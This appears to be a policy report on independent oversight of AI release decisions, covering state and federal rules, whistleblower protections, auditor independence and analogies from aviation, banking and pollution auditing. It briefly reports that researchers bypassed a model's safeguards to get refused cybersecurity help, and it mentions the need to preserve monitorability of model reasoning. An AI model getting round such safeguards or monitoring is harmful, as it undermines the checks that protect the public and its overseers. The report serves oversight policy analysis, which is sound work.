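*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this approach. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence that public bodies can check. But the paper concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. For an approval gate, a summary of the risks doesn't show whether anyone objected, and the emergency office doesn't routinely receive a record of the deliberations.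 The state took one step towards outside checks this autumn by passing laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The act creates an office to assess these developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The new office will sit alongside examiners who are used to dealing with reluctant companies, although few of these examiners will know much about AI.

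| Body | What it may see of an approval | What it can do | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own test results and whatever the developer shares | Advise the developer, publish research | Tests by agreement |
| US CAISSI | Its own test results, including from models without safeguards | Advise developers and other agencies | No permanent head; not publishing |
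| EU AI Office | The company's account of how and why it went ahead; more on request | Demand documents, test models, order changes or withdrawal, fine | First requests sent in August |
| California's emergency office and attorney general | Published framework, summaries of internal risk, incident reports | Attorney general can sue | In force since January |
| New York's new AI office | Safety protocols, incident reports | Assess developers and report annually; attorney general can sue | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

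### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US federal government has none of these statutory powers over approvals, but in June 2026 it showed it could stop a release anyway.

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of the models' hacking abilities. Under its terms, the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

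A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, contacted the administration. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the model in a private letter, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. The controls also covered Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart to Fable 5.

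The department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, and reportedly gave it as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* gives both sides' accounts. Anthropic said other models already on the market could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official described the controls as a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

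Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other developers can't use them as a guide.

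On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so its agreement was voluntary only in name. The think tank opposes the administration on much else, but Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, reached the same view in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. Ball accepted that the dangers were real but complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission.

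No internal auditor, board committee or outside evaluator could have taken a leading model offline in one evening against the company's wishes. But the government was acting as an approver rather than a monitor of approvals. It reacted to a weakness in the model and gave no public sign of asking how Anthropic's approvers had decided the safeguards were good enough. Once the government decides which models may be released, its decisions also need to be checked by someone else, as do those of OpenAI's safety committee.

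### Criteria that nobody can read

Agencies finished the voluntary framework around the start of August but didn't publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page text titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

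There is good reason to keep some of this secret, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the test itself is also valuable because any workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous ability as its foundation.

When the criteria for restricting a model are secret, outsiders can't tell a sound decision from a political one. They have reason to doubt the decision in Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's. If the criteria had been public, Anthropic could at least have asked a court whether Fable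 5 met them.

The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI review models and that the export-control bureau be allowed to restrict a model only after a written CAISI finding. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The Council also warns that if testing is combined with punishment, companies may withhold information from testers for fear of triggering a ban. A regulator with power to demand records would reduce that problem, since it wouldn't have to rely on what companies volunteer.

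### The argument for self-policing

The administration says it wants to avoid regulation. In the June order, it promises not to "stifle" innovation with burdensome rules. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" when they signed the White House Accord in September. The administration presents AI as a strategic contest, especially with China, in which delay is a disadvantage. The accord allows for its steps to become law later.

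This position has more merit than its critics usually allow. The companies understand their models better than any agency does, and rules about AI go out of date quickly. Ball, who wanted clearer rules, warned in June that a safety standard written the next day might be irrelevant by September. A company can change its tests in a week, whereas Congress can take years to amend a law.

Critics answer that companies have too much money at stake. Maurice Mitchell, who leads the Working Families Party, said the public can't trust a multi-billion-dollar industry to regulate itself, according to Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (2026). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that relying on the companies while leaving the government's role unclear weakens independent checks. By early November, the administration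 still hadn't explained how it would monitor whether companies were carrying out the accord.

Even one of the signers wants the state to have more power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a June essay that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein, who quotes the essay, adds that Amodei presumably did not have the "standardless" letter to Anthropic in mind.

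The best evidence against the administration's case is that when it believed a model was dangerous in June, it didn't leave the matter to the company. A government that will intervene in an emergency needs to know beforehand which gates work, and it can't learn that from a voluntary accord with no reporting duty. The argument about expertise and speed supports letting companies design their own gates, but not letting them decide whether those gates have failed.

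### Boeing employees working for the regulator

A regulator with strong powers can still leave most of the checking to the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that each new aircraft design is safe, but it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of this work on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees belonged to the unit that did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers.

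The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans (32%) to Boeing at first and 79 (91%) by the end of the project.

The most important part was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, as it did in both fatal crashes. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the inspector general reported in 2021 that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change.

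The House transportation committee's 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important safety information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test and did not report it. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of employees in this role said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

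Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must now approve the company employees who act for it and examine critical safety assumptions before delegating certain tasks. The law also forbids managers to interfere with these employees. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who loses work first.

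Congress kept delegation because abolishing it would have been expensive. In 2019, the FAA's acting head estimated that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. A government AI office will face the same problem on a smaller budget, and will probably have to rely on company auditors for routine checks. The office should keep the most important decisions and be able to take back delegated work, as the FAA did in 2019 when it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. The FAA returned part of that work only in 2025.

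### Examiners who work inside banks

Another option is to station government employees inside the company, as US regulators do at large banks. Unlike METR's team at Anthropic, bank examiners have legal authority. The risk is that examiners who spend years inside a bank begin to share its point of view.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His confidential 2009 report, based on interviews with about two dozen employees, said that staff deferred too much to banks and were afraid to speak up. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The report also said that staff diluted their findings to reach agreement among themselves.

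The New York Fed reorganised its supervision and hired new experts, including Carmen Segarra, whom it assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011. It dismissed her after seven months. Segarra said it did so because she had refused to change a critical finding. ProPublica and *This American Life* released her secret recordings of meetings in 2014. The New York Fed rejected her account, and she lost her lawsuit. The Beim report and the recordings both concern the New York Fed alone, so they show that examiners can become too close to a bank but not how often it happens.

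Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi tested for leniency on a much larger scale in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many US banks on a fixed timetable, so the researchers could compare how the two treated the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones. The researchers found no sign that the state supervisors were hoping for jobs in banking. Concern for the local economy and, to some extent, a lack of resources better explained the difference.

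In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), Yadav Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found that after a regulator closed a local office, the banks it had supervised from there took on more debt and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. This suggests that what supervisors learn by being close to banks outweighs the independence they lose. The result may not fully apply to resident examiners, who work inside the banks rather than in local offices.

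These findings favour placing government examiners inside AI companies and regularly having someone else check their work. Two public bodies could take turns examining a company's releases, as federal and state supervisors do with banks. If one kept finding faults that the other had missed, both would have to explain why.

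## Employees and whistleblower channels

Employees see much more than even an examiner with a desk inside the company, who sees mostly the files and meetings that somebody thinks to show. An engineer may notice the same day that a retrained copy of M has gone live as a "minor fix". The internal auditors in the earlier example found this only by comparing two lists covering a whole year. The committee's secretary may hear the chair say that the launch date can't move, a remark no one will enter in the deliberation record. The testers know whether their report reached the approvers a week or an hour before the vote.

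The best argument for having employees monitor approval gates is that, while auditors come on a schedule and review a sample, at least one employee is present at every approval and, for now, at almost every bypass. This will become less true as AI agents take over more of the engineering. A whistleblower channel lets employees report what they saw to someone who can act on it, usually with some protection against punishment.

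### How corporate fraud comes to light

Nobody has collected figures on how failed approval gates come to light, so the nearest evidence concerns fraud. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collected from its members 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, internal audit 15% and external audit 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed about 24% of all cases (0.43 × 0.55), more than both kinds of audit combined. The true share may be higher, because 14% of the tips were anonymous and some of those may have come from employees.

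Employees had a smaller lead in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers used news coverage to identify who first prompted each revelation. They excluded the 34% that came to light through the companies' own governance. Of the rest, employees exposed 17%, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

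Dyck and colleagues also studied what makes employees report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and often rewards whistleblowers with 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. In other industries, they exposed 14%. The researchers found no sign that the retaliation protections Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect. Of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

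Fraud is an imperfect comparison. A colleague who spots a false invoice knows that something is wrong, whereas everyone involved in an approval where nobody really checks anything may believe they are doing their job. Almost a third of ACFE's tips came from customers and vendors, who never see an approval gate. External auditors mostly check financial statements, so their 2% is weak evidence about auditors hired to examine approvals. Both studies cover only frauds that somebody found.

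Detection is also slow. The typical fraud in ACFE's data lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and a failed gate could let several more models through in that time.

The figures still make it hard to defend monitoring that relies on audits alone. They also suggest that legal protection from retaliation may not be enough to get people to speak up, and most of the new AI rules offer that protection but no reward.

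### Following one report

Suppose the engineer who noticed the retrained copy of M works in San Francisco and decides to report it under California's SB 53.

The act's whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may not cover an engineer who deploys software. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a breach of a statute, such as the company skipping a review that its published framework had promised.

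Whether whistleblowers are protected also depends on what they report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. That threshold applies to reports of danger, but the act also protects reports that a developer has broken the act, so someone reporting a bypass needn't show that M could hurt anyone.

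The engineer can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. ACFE found that whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, who here may be the person who recorded the retraining as a minor fix. Large developers must therefore also offer an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports. But anonymity gives the engineer little protection if only three people knew about the retraining, because the company then has only three people to suspect.

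The company must then update the engineer every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report being shared. Nothing else guarantees that anyone above management will hear of the bypass, and a quarter is almost as long as the gap between two major releases. The company should send such a report to the directors the same day.

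Employees in Europe can report to the EU AI Office, which opened an online tool in November 2025 that lets it ask reporters questions without learning who they are. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco can also write to the AI Office, but would have trouble using European law to contest a dismissal in California.

The United States has no federal equivalent. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would create one. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the original bill quickly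 by unanimous consent in late September, but that it was still pending in early November.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Office and directive | Proposed US act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may report | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learned of the matter through work, including contractors and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
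| About what | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security that could allow theft of advanced AI |
| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague able to investigate | Company channel or authorities; the public in limited circumstances | Regulators, attorney general, Congress, a manager, or a colleague able to investigate |
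| Anonymity | Large developers must offer it internally | AI Office offers it; for company channels, national law decides | No provision |
| Reply owed | Monthly update | Acknowledgement within seven days; response normally within three months | None |
| Who outside management sees it | Directors, every quarter | The authority, if the employee reports there | Only those whom the employee tells |
| After retaliation | Employee can sue; company must show it would have acted anyway | Company must show that it had other grounds | Reinstatement, double back pay and compensation |

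The proposed act offers strong remedies but does not require any company to set up a reporting channel. It would help the engineer after a dismissal but do little to get the report to a director.

The bill's remedies may also be small compared with what an employee could lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. Double back pay might not replace that much. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want the bill to cover equity explicitly, because courts have not settled how to treat shares that an employee has yet to receive. They also want it to protect employees' immigration status, since someone on a work visa who loses their job can also lose the right to stay in the country.

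Company policies can cover more than these laws do. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations of the framework or about how the company implements it. Concerns about implementation could include a complaint that the advisory group no longer argues about anything. Employees may also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material, so they can judge an approval decision they weren't present for.

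In 2025, Anthropic's framework let staff report non-compliance anonymously to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and let them take complaints about that officer to directors instead. Because the officer also helped approve deployments, a complaint that an approval was given without real review should go straight to the directors.

### A poor approval that breaks no law

The engineer can show that the gate was bypassed fairly easily, because anyone can see that the review is missing. The secretary of the committee that had five hours to review a 300-page safety case will find it harder to show that the gate failed, because the company's framework requires a review and a vote, and both took place.

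Under SB 53, the secretary could report a breach only by showing that the company had failed to follow its framework or had made materially misleading statements about following it. To report a danger, the secretary would need reasonable cause to believe that M poses one. But the secretary is worried that the committee would have approved M even if it were dangerous, and may have no view on whether it is.

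The federal bill only partly closes this gap. It protects reports of danger even when the employer has broken no law, which LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers its most important feature. Sayidali and colleagues point out that many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal. But the danger must still be "substantial and specific", and a committee that can't refuse approval is a weakness in the company's defences rather than a specific danger.

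The bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, but Gitau and colleagues warn that an employer could point to almost any response as proof that it had acted appropriately. At an approval gate, the company could cite the meeting's vote and written reasons to argue that the secretary's report was not protected, even though the report was a complaint about that vote and those reasons. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase and add protection for reports of breaches of state AI law. Without that addition, the federal bill might not protect an employee who reported a violation of SB 53.

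Even with these changes, few legislatures are likely to make it an offence to hold an approval meeting that is only a formality. Companies can more easily list examples of reportable failures in their own policies, such as evidence that arrived too late to read, an objection the chair closed without answering, or an approver who believed they could not refuse. An employee would then need to report only what happened, not argue that it was illegal or that the model was dangerous.

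### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all spoken openly about the dangers of AI. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Balesni had also worked on. Both men wanted the company to preserve monitorability, the ability to follow what a model is thinking by reading its reasoning. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for such a slowdown.

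OpenAI first said that three people, whom it didn't name, had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees, and each posted an account of the dismissal on X. Korbak wrote that the head of safety had told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge. He said the only reason anyone gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that he received no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). He believed the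 real reason was his months of warnings about monitorability.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The letter adds that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports the three as saying that board members and senior executives knew about their outside contacts. The three also denied being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI models whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

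OpenAI told Wang that she had lost her job for opening an executive's email, according to Financial Express. She replied that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove the access, without success. She said she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found clear violations and "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter. It denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. The letter had recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve monitorability and support open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI had already told staff in an internal memo that it strongly agreed with these recommendations.

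OpenAI dismissed three people who had raised safety concerns, two of whom had worked on an outside investigation that embarrassed the company. Nobody outside the company has seen the evidence against them or knows exactly which rules OpenAI believes they broke. METR declined to comment. The timing and the vague reasons are grounds for suspicion, but OpenAI may have had good cause and chosen to keep personnel matters private, as employers often do. Thezvi observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's history, but that history doesn't show what these three people did.

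One of their fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to back away from METR. In November, however, OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR, though for narrower work than METR had proposed.

Outsiders were equally unable to judge an earlier case. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and denied any link to her objections. She denied the discrimination.

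### Talking to an outside auditor

The October case exposes a weakness in the law, whoever is right about the facts. SB 53 and the proposed federal act protect people who report to public authorities, or to managers or colleagues who can act. The EU directive also protects people who go public in limited circumstances. None of the three clearly protects an employee who talks to an independent auditor. An employee could try to argue that a hired auditor is a colleague "working for the employer", as the federal bill puts it, but an auditor is useful because it doesn't quite work for the employer.

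Gitau and colleagues note that researchers at evaluation organisations often test models under a partnership with the developer, without being its employees or contractors. If such a researcher reported a company for picking out its most flattering test results, the bill as written would probably not protect the researcher. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public model under a written agreement.

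Everything outside auditors learn from conversation therefore depends on the company's goodwill. OpenAI's attestation rule already limits what Apollo may publish from interviews. After October, an employee deciding whether to be frank with an assessor also has to consider whether an ordinary answer might later count as mishandling information. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which any company with embedded evaluators should do at a minimum.

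Companies can't promise that contact with an auditor excuses any misconduct, since an employee could then leak trade secrets and claim to be cooperating. They could instead have independent directors review the evidence before dismissing anyone who has recently worked with an auditor. The directors would then tell the auditor whether the evidence supports the stated reason. OpenAI could have kept the details private this way and still given its staff some reason to believe its explanation.

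Gitau and colleagues suggest a legal version, in which a court would presume retaliation if an employer punished someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer proved otherwise. METR's findings on the Hugging Face break-in were published in August, so a law that applied this rule to conversations with auditors might have required OpenAI to show its evidence in Korbak's case.

### When nobody reports anything

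A whistleblower channel may receive no reports because the company has no problems to report or because employees are afraid to report them. Some Boeing employees who knew about the alarming 737 MAX simulator test didn't tell the Federal Aviation Administration, so anyone who judged the plane by employee reports would have been reassured.

A short calculation shows how little silence can prove. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks, that the gate has failed, n the chance that an employee notices a failure, and s the chance that this employee speaks up. If nobody sends a false report, then:

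P(failed, given silence) = p(1 − ns) / [p(1 − ns) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the chance of a failure (p) is 20% and the chance that employees notice it (n) is 60%. Both figures are invented. If employees who notice a failure speak up 70% of the time (s), a year of silence lowers the estimated chance of failure from 20% to about 13%. If they speak up only 10% of the time, it falls to 19%, and the directors have learned almost nothing from the silence. A run of dismissals that staff believe to be unfair would lower s, and the inbox would look better than before because fewer reports would arrive.

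The thousand signatures on the July letter don't show that s is high, because signing a public appeal with many others takes less courage than accusing one's own committee, a week before a launch, of approving a model it hadn't understood.

Companies can test parts of a whistleblower channel directly. Two independent directors could arrange for someone to send a test report through it, describing an invented bypass in realistic detail. They would time the acknowledgement, see who opened the report, and check whether it reached the board unaltered and whether anyone tried to identify the sender. Staff should know that such tests happen, though not when, and the directors should reveal each one before anybody faces an accusation. These tests can't show whether a real employee would dare to use the channel.

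For that, a company can ask its staff. An outside firm could run an anonymous survey of everyone who prepares, attends or carries out approvals, with a few plain questions:

- Could the approvers have refused the last major release after the company had set its launch date?
- Have you seen a model move ahead without the required decision?
- Have you kept back an objection because of what it might cost you?
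- If you saw a bypass tomorrow, would you report it, and to whom?

Anonymity is difficult in a small group. Five committee members can easily guess who gave the one bad answer, so the firm should combine their answers with those of the staff around them. It can also let chance protect each person. Everyone privately tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads and says "yes" on tails, whatever the truth. No single "yes" then reveals anything, but the firm can still estimate the true share:

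true share = 2 × (share who said "yes") − 1

If 36 of 60 employees answer "yes" when asked whether they withheld an objection, the estimated share who did is 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 20%. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. The method therefore works better for surveying several hundred staff than for surveying a single committee. An auditor should interview committee members in private instead.

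## What makes a watcher independent

Independence consists of several separate arrangements, and a watcher can have some without the others. METR, for example, takes no payment from the companies it evaluates but depends on them for access. Protection from dismissal also matters, because an approver will say little in a private interview if the chief executive can dismiss the interviewer.

### Seven questions to ask

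An outsider can answer most of the questions below from contracts, budgets and public statements. The table applies them to METR's team at Anthropic and to the internal auditors who examined model M's release gate in the earlier example, assuming the auditors' company follows professional standards.

| Question | Good answer | Internal auditors at M's company | METR at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
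| Who selects the watcher? | Someone with no stake in the release | Directors appoint the head, who hires the rest | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | A fund outside the company's control | The company, from a budget that executives can squeeze | Donors |
| Who can dismiss it? | Nobody during a fixed term, except for misconduct | Directors, in the case of the head | Anthropic, by ending its access |
| Who sets its scope? | The watcher | The board, which approves the audit plan | METR, within the access it has |
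| Who controls publication? | The watcher, apart from narrow redactions | Directors; the public normally sees nothing | METR, apart from narrow redactions |
| May its staff hold shares or later join the company? | No shares, and a waiting period before any job | Staff often own shares and hope for promotion | No shares; staff could later want a job at an AI company |
| Did it help to design what it checks? | No | No, if auditors observe a cooling-off period | METR has advised AI companies on safety frameworks |

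The main problem with internal auditors is their financial stake in the company. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, so an auditor whose finding delays a release could reduce the value of their own savings. The company could solve this by paying anyone who audits the gate entirely in cash.

METR's main problem is that it depends on AI companies for access. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is very hard to achieve. METR acknowledges on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens (use of their models) for its evaluations, research and engineering. If METR upset every leading developer, it would still have money but might have very few models to evaluate.

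It is easy to overlook whether a watcher helped design what it monitors. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), its staff have helped AI companies develop their safety frameworks. That does little harm when METR checks whether approvers followed a framework, but if METR had to assess whether the framework was strict enough, it might be judging its own advice.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that these arrangements change what auditors report comes from a two-year randomised trial involving factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

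From 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. Every audit team needed four members with suitable degrees, had to requalify every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports.

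Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose 233 of them for a new system.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
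| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned one at random |
| Fee | Negotiated with the plant | 45,000 rupees from a central pool |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely readings matched the repeats |

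Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some plants under the old system. The auditors there didn't expect this, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the real pollution.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant as meeting the standard. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when 59% did. They reported 73% of plants as being between 75% and 100% of the limit, when only 19% were. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Someone monitoring an approval gate could look for the same pattern, such as a long run of test results that all clear the ten-hour rule by about an hour.

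Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten the year before the trial. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

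The new system didn't end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements. The researchers tested the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat measurements achieve little if plants can still hire auditors known for leniency, and random assignment doesn't help much if the fee doesn't cover the work. A higher fee alone doesn't stop the plant from paying the auditor on the side.

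A pollution reading also has a right answer, which a second team can look for ten days later, whereas no instrument can measure whether a committee would have been willing to refuse a model. The trial is therefore better evidence about the factual parts of a gate audit, such as when a test report arrived, than about the auditor's judgment of the approvers. Still, auditors are probably at least as tempted to please a client when nobody can measure their errors.

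### What could work with only a few AI auditors

The central pool is the easiest part to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start it with money from its founding members. An auditor paid by the fund wouldn't lose income by displeasing one company. But if the companies also ran the fund, they could jointly favour lenient auditors. The companies should therefore pay by a fixed formula and have no say in which auditors get the work.

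The fund should also set a realistic fee. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. A firm that offers to audit a major release for the price of three person-weeks is probably planning to skip some of the work, as the cheap auditors in Gujarat did.

Assigning the watcher at random would remove the main reward for leniency, because no organisation could win the next contract by going easy on the company. Perhaps four organisations are qualified, and one of these may have helped to design the gate while another sells the company other services, but a lottery between the remaining two would still have this effect. The company could object to the organisation chosen only by showing a conflict of interest. A lottery could also decide which individuals an organisation sends, or which of the year's smaller updates get a full audit.

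The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time, so that they can't carry secrets to a rival. If the rule applied to whole organisations, fewer evaluators would be available and each would depend on a single company. Applying it only to individuals would protect the same secrets and greatly reduce both problems.

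Repeat checks need few people. The engineering colleges that checked auditors' work in the Gujarat trial never audited the plants themselves, so they weren't competing with the auditors. University researchers or staff from a government institute could do the same job for approval gates by reopening one in five of an auditor's files, or two or three of the twelve in the earlier example. They should choose the files after the auditor has finished.

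Bonuses for accuracy are the hardest part to transfer. They could work for facts such as dates and digital fingerprints. But if auditors earned more whenever a second reader agreed with their judgment of the approvers, they would have a reason to write what they expected the second reader to think.

### Current rules and proposals

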